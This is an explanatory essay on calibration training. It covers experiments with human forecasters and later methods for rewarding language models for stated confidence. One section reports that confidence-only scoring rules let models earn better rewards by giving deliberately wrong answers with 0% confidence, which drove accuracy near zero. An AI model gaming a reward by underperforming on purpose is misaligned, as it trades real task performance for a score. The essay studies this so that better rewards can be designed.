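A doctor who thinks pneumonia is 20% likely should therefore treat it, and can do so while still giving the probability as 20%. The doctors in the 1982 study seemed to work roughly like this. Most had a cutoff above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, but the cutoffs differed widely between doctors.

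Caution doesn't seem to be the main reason for doctors' high estimates. If it were, they should overestimate dangerous diseases most and have little reason to exaggerate harmless ones. The large overestimates for cancer fit this pattern, but the urinary infection in Morgan and colleagues' survey doesn't. Practitioners put the chance of infection at 20% when it was at most 1%, for a patient who had bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Caution also can't explain the answer of 95% to the question about an imaginary test, because there was no patient to protect. Schulman and colleagues' physicians underestimated heart disease in the patients most likely to have it, although a cautious doctor would have had the most reason to overestimate it in those patients.

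## Is seeing outcomes enough? Experiments on calibration training

The Pennsylvania doctors who learned to stop overestimating the probability of strep throat had several kinds of training at once. Experimenters can test each kind separately by assigning people to see the outcomes, get a summary of their own record, or get nothing, and comparing the groups.

### Training without answers

In the first experiment of *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants unusually heavy practice, with 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions. According to Stone and Opel, participants answered two-choice general knowledge questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After each session they received their own calibration curve, Brier score and overconfidence, and spent 5 to 10 minutes discussing the results.

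Participants learned a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and the other ten sessions added little. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

The speed makes sense statistically. If a person is 75% confident on average but right 65% of the time, it takes about 91 answers to detect that gap by the two-standard-error rule, and one session included 200.

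They also became better calibrated without seeing any outcomes. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a follow-up study, mentions that participants never learned the correct answer to any question during training. For example, they could learn that their "90%" answers were right only 75% of the time without knowing which ones were wrong. Only the person preparing such a summary needs to know the outcomes.

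The training carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgment and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, and the experiments could not show why.

### Outcomes against summaries

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Onkal compared outcome feedback with summaries of forecasters' performance. Participants forecast 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions, picking a winner for each game and stating how likely they were to be right. Before each of the last three sessions, one group saw the previous outcomes, while other groups also got feedback about their calibration, their resolution or a more detailed statistical breakdown of their scores.

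Outcome feedback alone had very little effect. Calibration feedback made people better calibrated and less overconfident, and they improved in a single step between the second and third sessions. Resolution feedback helped little more than outcome feedback, which is unsurprising, since people may learn that they can't tell winners from losers without learning how to do so.

Part of the improvement could be a statistical artifact, because people who received calibration feedback also began to use fewer different probabilities. With only 55 forecasts, this alone lowers measured miscalibration. For example, if a perfectly calibrated person's forecasts are all near 70%, chance will produce an average miscalibration score of about 0.042 if they use 11 different probabilities and about 0.019 if they use five. But the resolution group also used fewer probabilities and didn't improve in the same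 way. Using fewer probabilities also can't explain why the calibration group became less overconfident on average.

Onkal and Muradoglu ran a similar four-week experiment on stock prices in Istanbul. They randomly assigned 68 business students to three groups. Each week, the students divided 100% probability among six ranges of price change for each of 34 stocks. One group then saw the new prices, and another saw the results marked beside their own forecasts. The third also received an overall score and a comparison of their average probability for each range with how often that range had occurred. The table gives each group's median miscalibration and Brier score. With six ranges, the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

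| What the group received | Miscalibration, first and last week | Brier score, first and last week |
|---|---|---|
| New prices | 0.061, 0.035 | 0.873, 0.882 |
| Results beside own forecasts | 0.088, 0.030 | 0.914, 0.891 |
| The same, plus a score and calibration table | 0.078, 0.029 | 0.887, 0.818 |
| Nothing (imaginary forecaster who gives every range the same chance) | 0.079, 0.057 | 0.833, 0.833 |

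Calibration improved in all three groups, but that alone doesn't show that seeing outcomes is enough. The imaginary forecaster in the last row learned nothing and still improved by 0.022, because price changes in the final week happened to be spread more evenly across the ranges. The group that saw only prices improved by 0.026, so this more even spread may account for most of its gain.

Only the group with the calibration table significantly improved its Brier score, and only that group ended with a better score than the imaginary forecaster. This suggests that summaries work better than bare outcomes, although the significance tests compared each group with its own first week, not with the other groups. A few weeks in one market are also weak evidence for a general rule. In the second week, miscalibration rose sharply to about 0.37 in every group, regardless of feedback.

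Summaries have a better record overall than outcomes alone, but they don't always help. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel cite one experiment in which outcomes combined with performance feedback worked no better than outcomes alone, and two in which performance feedback did not help.

### What outcomes alone can teach

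Most of these studies lacked a group that saw no outcomes, because football results and share prices are hard to keep secret. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) avoided this problem by using past inflation figures from 20 unnamed countries.

For each country, participants saw inflation from 2009 to 2018 and forecast the figure for 2019. They then stated the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true value, so if inflation was 2%, a forecast between 1.6% and 2.4% counted as correct. After each of the first ten countries, participants in one group saw the true figure next to their own forecast, while those in the other group received no feedback. Neither group received feedback on the last ten countries. The analysis covered 87 people.

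| Average over both halves | With outcomes | Without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast too high by | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| Random error in forecasts | 0.78 points | 0.68 points |
| Total size of error | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence | 24 points | 33 points |

Seeing outcomes reduced people's tendency to forecast too much inflation but made their forecasts more erratic, and the two effects cancelled out. Niu and Harvey suggest that people who saw the outcomes realized how much inflation fluctuates and tried to imitate the fluctuations. That is a mistake, because a forecaster who can't predict the fluctuations should stay close to the average or trend.

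The effect on confidence is less impressive than it looks in the table, because seeing outcomes seems to have stopped overconfidence from growing without reducing it. People who saw outcomes were overconfident by 24 points in both halves of the experiment. Among those who saw none, overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38, apparently because they expected to get better with practice and didn't. The difference between the groups lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something and were not just trying harder while they knew they would see the results.

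The people who got feedback still had a lot of room to improve. Their forecasts were within 20% of the true figure only about a quarter of the time. Their Brier scores averaged 0.29, which is worse than the score of about 0.19 they would have had by always saying "25%".

Outcome feedback seems to help more when the questions are alike. Niu and Harvey describe an experiment by Winman and Juslin in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Overconfidence disappeared after two or three blocks of 40 questions with feedback, but remained in a group without it. Keren found that feedback on unrelated general-knowledge questions had no effect. Subbotin found that feedback reduced underconfidence on easy questions about European capitals and countries, but it didn't reduce overconfidence on hard ones and had no effect on unrelated questions. In an experiment with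 ten people per group, Zakay did find an effect with unrelated questions, but only when people answered on a computer.

These results fit Keren's idea that people need similar cases to learn from. They also help explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training worked with a mixture of general-knowledge questions. The answers had nothing in common, but the summary grouped them all as examples of the same thing, the participant's use of "90%".

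### Fewer, missing and late outcomes

In a second experiment with 388 people, Niu and Harvey gave participants feedback ten times, five times, twice or never during the first ten countries. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about five points on average, and giving it twice worked as well as giving it ten times. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, because a comparison of all the groups found no significant effect on overconfidence. The effect was significant only when the researchers compared everyone who had received feedback with everyone who hadn't.

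Two outcomes are far too few to reveal someone's hit rate, but people also saw how large their errors were. A person who forecast 1.11% and then learned that the true figure was 0.48% might reasonably become less sure of the next forecast, and it takes few such errors to learn this. The causes-of-death experiment needed many more outcomes, perhaps because people there learned only whether each answer was right or wrong.

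The second experiment also tested the effect of hiding some outcomes. In one version, people who received feedback twice saw the results for only two of the ten countries. Their forecasts were no more biased than those of people who saw all ten. But a fixed schedule determined which results they saw, so they saw a fair sample of outcomes, unlike the doctors who X-rayed only the patients they suspected of having pneumonia.

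Experiments on selective feedback have had mixed results. It did no harm in *Constructivist Coding*, but it made the investors studied by Barron and colleagues too optimistic. Both experiments mainly studied decisions rather than stated probabilities. They support the view that unrepresentative outcomes can mislead people, but they don't establish that such outcomes cause poor calibration.

There is even less direct evidence that prompt feedback improves calibration. None of these training experiments gave two groups the same outcomes on the same questions and varied only the delay. The football forecasters improved with calibration feedback that arrived a week late, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants received feedback only after answering 200 questions. In research on movement skills, which Niu and Harvey also review, people who received summaries after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts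 made larger errors during practice than people who received feedback every time, but did better once the feedback stopped. One explanation is that people put in more effort when they can't rely on constant correction. These results may not apply to judging probabilities, but they are a reason to doubt that faster feedback is always better.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a mathematical argument for prompt outcome feedback. It considers a judge whose probabilities are consistent with one another and who revises them correctly given new evidence. Such a judge will always expect to be calibrated if they know how every earlier case turned out before judging the next. Without outcomes, the judge can expect this only if the events are independent.

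For example, suppose 100 shares have a 70% chance of all rising with the market and a 30% chance of all falling. An analyst who must forecast every share in advance should give each a 70% chance of rising, but will look badly miscalibrated whatever happens, because either all of them will rise or none will. If the analyst sees the first share's result before forecasting the rest, they can give the other 99 a 100% or 0% chance of rising and be right every time. The prompt outcome helps by providing information about the market, but it doesn't teach the analyst how far to trust their own judgment.

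### Training, scoring and selection in a long tournament

A forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, shows how well people can do when many outcomes come late. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. The 344 questions included who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Questions stayed open for 1 to 549 days, 114 on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time.

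On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and right 63.3% of the time. They were still overconfident at the top of the scale. They were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and right in 84% of those.

Slow outcomes evidently don't rule out good calibration. But the 549 days make the tournament look like a stronger test of whether feedback must be prompt than it is. Many forecasts were made shortly before a question closed. About three questions closed each week across the tournament, so forecasters might wait months to learn one outcome while regularly learning others.

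Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught people to look up how often similar events had occurred, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them against overconfidence and excessive caution, and gave them a quiz with feedback on their accuracy.

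| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Random assignment lets us credit the training with roughly halving overconfidence among people who worked alone. The effect showed no sign of fading during the year. Forecasters could hardly have made this correction from outcomes alone, because the average forecaster answered 65 questions, and detecting a gap of 4.3 points by the two-standard-error rule takes more than 500.

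*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, gives some further support from a smaller tournament, in which 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers called the study exploratory and relied on comparing similar students, which is less convincing than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups.

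The untrained forecasters in the three-year tournament were also fairly well calibrated, which training can't explain. Scoring may explain it, but every forecaster received Brier scores and a place on a leaderboard, so there was no unscored group for comparison. The political experts in Tetlock's earlier research received no such scores and were overconfident by about 12 points, but they also answered different questions and differed from the tournament's forecasters in many other ways.

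The timing suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In the first month, confidence averaged 59.0% and accuracy 57.0%, although the organizers did not calculate any scores until ten questions had closed. Forecasters with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. If people had gradually learned from their scores how far to trust themselves, the experienced forecasters should have been better calibrated. Still, everyone may have been more careful from the start because they knew they would be scored.

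Selection may also explain the forecasters' good calibration. They were volunteers, and 63% had a master's degree or doctorate. Many spent several hours a week on the questions, and they could skip any they didn't want to answer. The results exclude the "superforecasters", so the good calibration didn't come from picking the best performers afterward. But people who volunteer to have hundreds of predictions scored may already be unusually careful with probabilities, like the one-third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants who did well on some tasks before training.

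Experiments on telling people their scores under a proper scoring rule have had mixed results. Onkal and Muradoglu cite two in which it did not help and one in which it did. A single score such as 0.22 is hard to learn from because it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high, too low or uninformative. A calibration table does show this, which may be why it tends to work better.

Harsher scoring need not help either. In five experiments, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, had people choose a number that depended on another number they could see. People learned only how many points each choice earned:

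points = 500 − a × (error)²

The researchers made the scoring harsher by increasing *a*. An error of 50 earned 475 points when *a* was 0.01, but lost 750 when it was 0.5. People performed best when the scoring was moderately harsh. Very lenient scoring gives good and bad choices nearly the same score, while very harsh scoring may drive people to abandon a sound approach after a small error. Rewards improved performance when scoring was lenient, but not when it was harsh. The experiment measured the quality of choices and not calibration, but it adds to the doubts about rewards. The Warsaw bridge players' forecasts did not noticeably improve when they were paid for accuracy.

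### A correction or better judgment?

People who become better calibrated after one round of feedback may have learned only to lower their confidence in every answer by, say, ten percentage points, without learning which answers deserve more confidence than others.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff looked for this problem three months to a year after the training. They gave 500 questions to 15 people they had trained, 12 untrained people and 8 experts, themselves included, who had read the research on overconfidence. Half of the questions were easy and half were hard. The researchers judged difficulty by comparing the two numbers behind each question, so that their measure didn't depend on the participants' mistakes. For example, it is easier to say which of two cities is larger when one has ten times the population of the other.

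They then calculated how far confidence followed accuracy:

sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions)/(accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard questions)

A person whose confidence rises as much as their accuracy scores 1, and a person who is equally confident about everything scores 0.

| Group | Correct | Overconfidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 6 points | 0.37 |
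| Trained | 67% | −3 points | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −7 points | 0.60 |

The trained people had the best calibration scores, so the benefits of training had apparently lasted. They claimed to be certain less than half as often as the untrained people, and were right 96% of the time when they did, compared with 85%. But they were no more sensitive to difficulty. They would have been neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right, and both this test and the last round of their training were close to that difficulty. Untrained people would have needed an easier test, where they got about 78% right. On an easier test, the trained people might have looked worse than the untrained people.

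The experts adjusted their confidence more to difficulty, but all eight were underconfident overall. Reading that people are overconfident had apparently lowered their confidence too far, though we can't be sure, because there were so few of them and they hadn't been tested earlier.

Niu and Harvey's results also look like a simple downward correction. Average confidence stayed close to 48% among people who saw outcomes and close to 57% among those who didn't, whether a country's inflation was easy or hard to forecast. Feedback lowered average confidence by a similar amount in both cases without teaching people which forecasts to trust.

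A commercial training course for intelligence analysts had the same weakness. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after the online course, which took three to four hours. It taught people to imagine choosing between a bet that paid $1,000 if their answer was right and a wheel that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who preferred the wheel was probably too confident and should lower their stated confidence. The course also taught people to imagine that they were wrong and explain why, and it gave them the answers and a summary of their performance after each practice test.

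The analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. They started out overconfident when giving 90% ranges and improved considerably, but they started out underconfident when judging statements true or false and became more so. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. This overstates their improvement, because the average combines ranges that were still too narrow with true-or-false answers that were too cautious.

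The analysts became less confident on both tasks. If they had become better at judging their own knowledge, they should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. Those who improved most on one task should also have tended to improve on the other, but improvements on the two tasks were unrelated. The study had no untrained group, so repeating the test could have caused some of the change, though it is hard to see why repetition alone would lower confidence on both tasks.

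Stone and Opel gave one group performance feedback on its judgments about art history and taught another group about the art itself. The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Teaching improved that ability but also increased overconfidence. Someone who needs to avoid overconfidence and tell right answers from wrong ones probably needs both kinds of training.

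Feedback does sometimes improve judgment. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), people saw a series of past values and gave a range for its future values, with a probability that the range would be right. They were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, even on new series, and they had not simply switched to huge ranges and very high probabilities. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to judge how erratic each series was, which would let them give wide ranges for erratic series and narrow ones for steady ones.

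Baranski and Petrusic also found a real improvement in resolution when they told people, after each difficult visual comparison, whether they were right. In both experiments, the material contained clues to how hard each case was, and feedback could teach people to use them. A general-knowledge question offers fewer clues beyond the feeling of knowing the answer. But a visible clue is not enough, because the people who saw the inflation figures did not learn to use them to judge how erratic each country had been.

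An organization that wants better forecasts needs to know whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were underconfident. A course that mainly lowers confidence would make such forecasts less useful. The organization would do better to begin with a table of its analysts' past forecasts and how often they came true.

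## How a language model can be trained to state calibrated confidence

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers can easily make a complete table of its past forecasts, which few organizations keep for their analysts. They can ask the model thousands of questions, have it state the probability that each answer is correct, and check every answer. They can also score those probabilities during training, so that each result changes how the model responds in future.

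### Learning from graded attempts

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically fine-tune it on examples of good answers, adjust it toward answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and gets a numerical reward for the result.

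Reinforcement learning is simplest when a computer can check the answer, as with a math problem. The model writes several attempts, and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

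The model gets far more feedback than any human expert. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 training questions with 32 attempts at each, or 640,000 graded answers. A Denver rain forecaster making 150 forecasts a year would need more than 4,000 years to see as many outcomes. The model also gets each grade within moments, and the grade is right unless the grader is faulty.

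### A reward that ignores confidence

All this feedback gives the model no incentive to state calibrated confidence if the reward depends only on correctness. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whether the model states 55% or 99%. If the true chance of being correct is 60%, the expected reward is 0.6 in both cases. The professional blackjack dealers were in a similar position, since they could do their job perfectly without judging the odds.

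Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, it answered 63% of the test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 percentage points, the same error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

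Training for correctness doesn't always increase calibration error. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on math problems. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 57%, and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 37 because its answers had improved. But its stated confidence became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Before training, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 61% of the time, counting ties as half. After training, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

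### The calibration of base models

A model also has a kind of unstated confidence. Before writing each token, it gives every possible token a probability, so researchers can ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Pretraining scores these probabilities with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and should therefore encourage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing OpenAI's GPT-4 report, describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training as harmful to calibration even when it improves accuracy.

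For example, suppose a base model gives "B" a 60% probability and "C" 40%, and these are the true chances that each is correct. If it picks answers at those rates, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks "B", it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for correctness therefore pushes the probability of writing "B" toward 100%, although "B" is still correct only 60% of the time.

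*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later extended the finding beyond multiple choice. It measured how models spread probability over answers with different meanings, and found good calibration even in base models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with proper scoring rules. They were better calibrated than the third version, which had also been trained on people's preferences, a step that doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

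Post-training may not cause all of the miscalibration in assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested assistants only in chat format, so the format could have caused some of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as a user's. The phrasing of a question also matters, and in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) it affected the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 more than the base version.

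A model with good token probabilities can still state its confidence poorly. When Damani and colleagues asked a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence, its calibration error was 53 points. Developers also can't rely on a base model's probabilities to judge an assistant's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, with five Qwen3 models, this worked worse than checking how often an assistant gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

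### Scoring the confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on stated confidence as well as correctness. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

c − (q − c)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

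p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and otherwise lowers the reward, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being correct. The expected reward is then p². (Any particular answer to a math problem is simply right or wrong. Here p means how often the answer is right in cases that the model can't tell apart from this one.)

The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

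| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Better answers also increase the reward. If the model finds a method that improves its chance of being correct from 60% to 70%, and its stated confidence increases to match, the expected reward rises from 0.36 to 0.49.

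### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The correctness term is necessary because a model, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the event it is forecasting. It can write an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence in it. With the Brier penalty alone, this scores a perfect 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success scores −0.24 on average.

When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score became perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies near zero on four sets of questions after training with the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone.

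A reward that includes a correctness term can still favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. If developers add the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success then earns about −0.07 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Trying to answer earns more only if the chance of success is above about 65%. With twice the usual Brier penalty in place of the logarithmic score, the threshold is 50%.

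Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, using reading questions with some of the source material missing. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
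| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The last two rewards lowered accuracy by the largest proportion on the hard questions, and some responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But Damani and colleagues lost only about three points of accuracy when they used the logarithmic score with a larger model on similar questions. Tan and colleagues saw no such problem when they gave the logarithmic score about a fifth of the weight.

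Developers may prefer a model that understates its confidence to one that overstates it, and a proper scoring rule can penalize overconfidence more heavily. In one of Tan and colleagues' rewards, a model that states confidence q receives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating the true chance of being correct still maximizes the expected reward, but if that chance is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward about twice as much as stating 40%. In most of their tests, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily made models less overconfident.

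### What training with scored confidence achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. With each answer, the model had to write an analysis of what might be wrong and then a confidence between 0 and 1.

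The new reward cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 3, and accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Keeping the model trained for correctness and training a second model to judge its answers gave an error of 7 points, but this method requires running two models. On math problems, both methods had an error of 10 points.

A model that stated 62% for every answer would have had almost no calibration error, so the trained model's error of 3 points is not enough to show skill. The constant model's Brier score would have been about 0.235, and the trained model's was 0.21, which gives the trained model a skill score of only about 10%. It could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained only for correctness.

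The improvement came mostly from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis. The gains also varied between models. Error fell from 38 points to 9 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 36 to 23 with Qwen3-8B.

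In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only the confidence that Llama-3-8B stated in its answers. The model answered a trivia question, then gave a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward was a logarithmic score applied to that confidence. Because the training didn't affect the answers, the model couldn't write a bad answer to earn a better score. Calibration error fell from 35 points to 2, and accuracy stayed at 63%. This is a safe way to calibrate a finished model, but it can't improve the answers.

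### The effect on accuracy

Researchers have disagreed about whether the combined reward lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, was 40.0% after training for correctness and 32.8% with the combined reward. Two later papers ran the same comparison on wider sets of problems: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). In the table, the first figure in each pair is for training on correctness alone and the second is for Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

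| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 37, 3 | 46, 21 |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9%, 72.7% | 26, 10 | 49, 25 |
| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, math | 57.4%, 56.5% | 37, 14 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, math | 64.2%, 65.3% | 32, 14 | 52, 31 |
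| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9%, 54.8% | 40, 22 | 50, 20 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6%, 66.0% | 32, 16 | 48, 22 |
| Lee and Lee: Llama-8B, math | 59.5%, 52.1% | 35, 29 | 53, 28 |

Accuracy usually changed by about two points or less, but Llama-8B lost seven points, so the reward can reduce accuracy considerably. Ma and colleagues' average loss is larger, about four points, when measured against a correctness-trained model that didn't have to state its confidence. That model scored 60.4%, and just asking it to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. They also found a loss of about five points on one set of programming problems, so the effect isn't limited to math.

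One possible reason is that the combined reward gives a weaker push toward correct answers when the model has little confidence. At a stated confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%, whereas a reward for correctness alone always gives a difference of 1. A model that rightly doubts its answers to hard problems may therefore improve more slowly on those problems.

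Ma and colleagues have another explanation. Answers that a model is confident in tend to be correct, so rewarding correct answers also raises confidence. If the model is already overconfident, training for correctness conflicts with training for calibration. They therefore applied the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated confidence. Accuracy rose to 60.8%, about the same as with training for correctness alone, and calibration error was 13 points.

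### New kinds of task

A calibrated model is most useful if its confidence can be trusted on questions unlike those it trained on. The table's last column shows calibration errors for models that trained on math or HotpotQA and then answered other kinds of question, including trivia and graduate-level science. These errors were 40% to 60% lower with the combined reward, which is somewhat encouraging, but at 20 to 31 points they were still large. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions, a model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

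Calibration can improve much more on some tasks than on others, which an average doesn't show. After the model in *Rewarding Doubt* trained on trivia, its calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 45 points to 11. On common-sense questions, the error hardly changed (28 points before and 29 after), although the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

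An easy test can make a badly calibrated model look good. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness stated confidence between 85% and 100% on nearly every question. It seemed well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions only because about 90% of its answers there were correct.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that calibration is a skill that can transfer separately from knowledge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math. On obscure factual questions, its calibration error was about as low as that of leading models of the time, although it knew far fewer of the answers. However, a model that knows few answers can also do well on this measure by giving low confidence to every answer.

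Other evidence suggests that self-assessment depends on the subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method for predicting a model's confidence from its internal activity. The method carried over between similar sets of questions, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and math. Similarly, meteorologists were well calibrated about rain but no better calibrated than students on general knowledge.

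Lee and Lee reduced errors on new tasks to between 16 and 19 points with three models. They had each model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and penalized high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When the answer was correct, they penalized any gap between the two confidences. Some of the improvement may come from simply lowering stated confidence, because under the extra penalties a model scores best by stating slightly less than its true chance of being correct. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being correct scores best by stating about 54%.

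### Why confidence stays high

Wang and colleagues found that even a proper scoring rule may not teach a model to use the whole confidence scale. They asked three models to state their confidence on math problems before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

This matters because reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. If a model almost never states 30% confidence, training can almost never reward it for doing so, even when 30% would have earned more. Training therefore mostly moves the model between a few high numbers. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B was about 39 points less accurate on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. On the sensitivity measure that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff applied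 to people, the model scored about 0.25, slightly below the 0.30 of the people they had trained.

Wang and colleagues added a stage of training to get the model used to stating lower confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own grade. If 10 of the 50 answers were correct, the target was 60% for the correct ones and 10% for the wrong ones, so the average target across all 50 equaled the success rate of 20%. The model was then trained on equal numbers of examples for every target. It learned to imitate the reasoning in correct answers only, but learned confidence from all the answers.

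When they followed this with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error was 9 points on math instead of 14, and 18 points on other tasks instead of 31. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. The extra stage also improved calibration with four other training methods.

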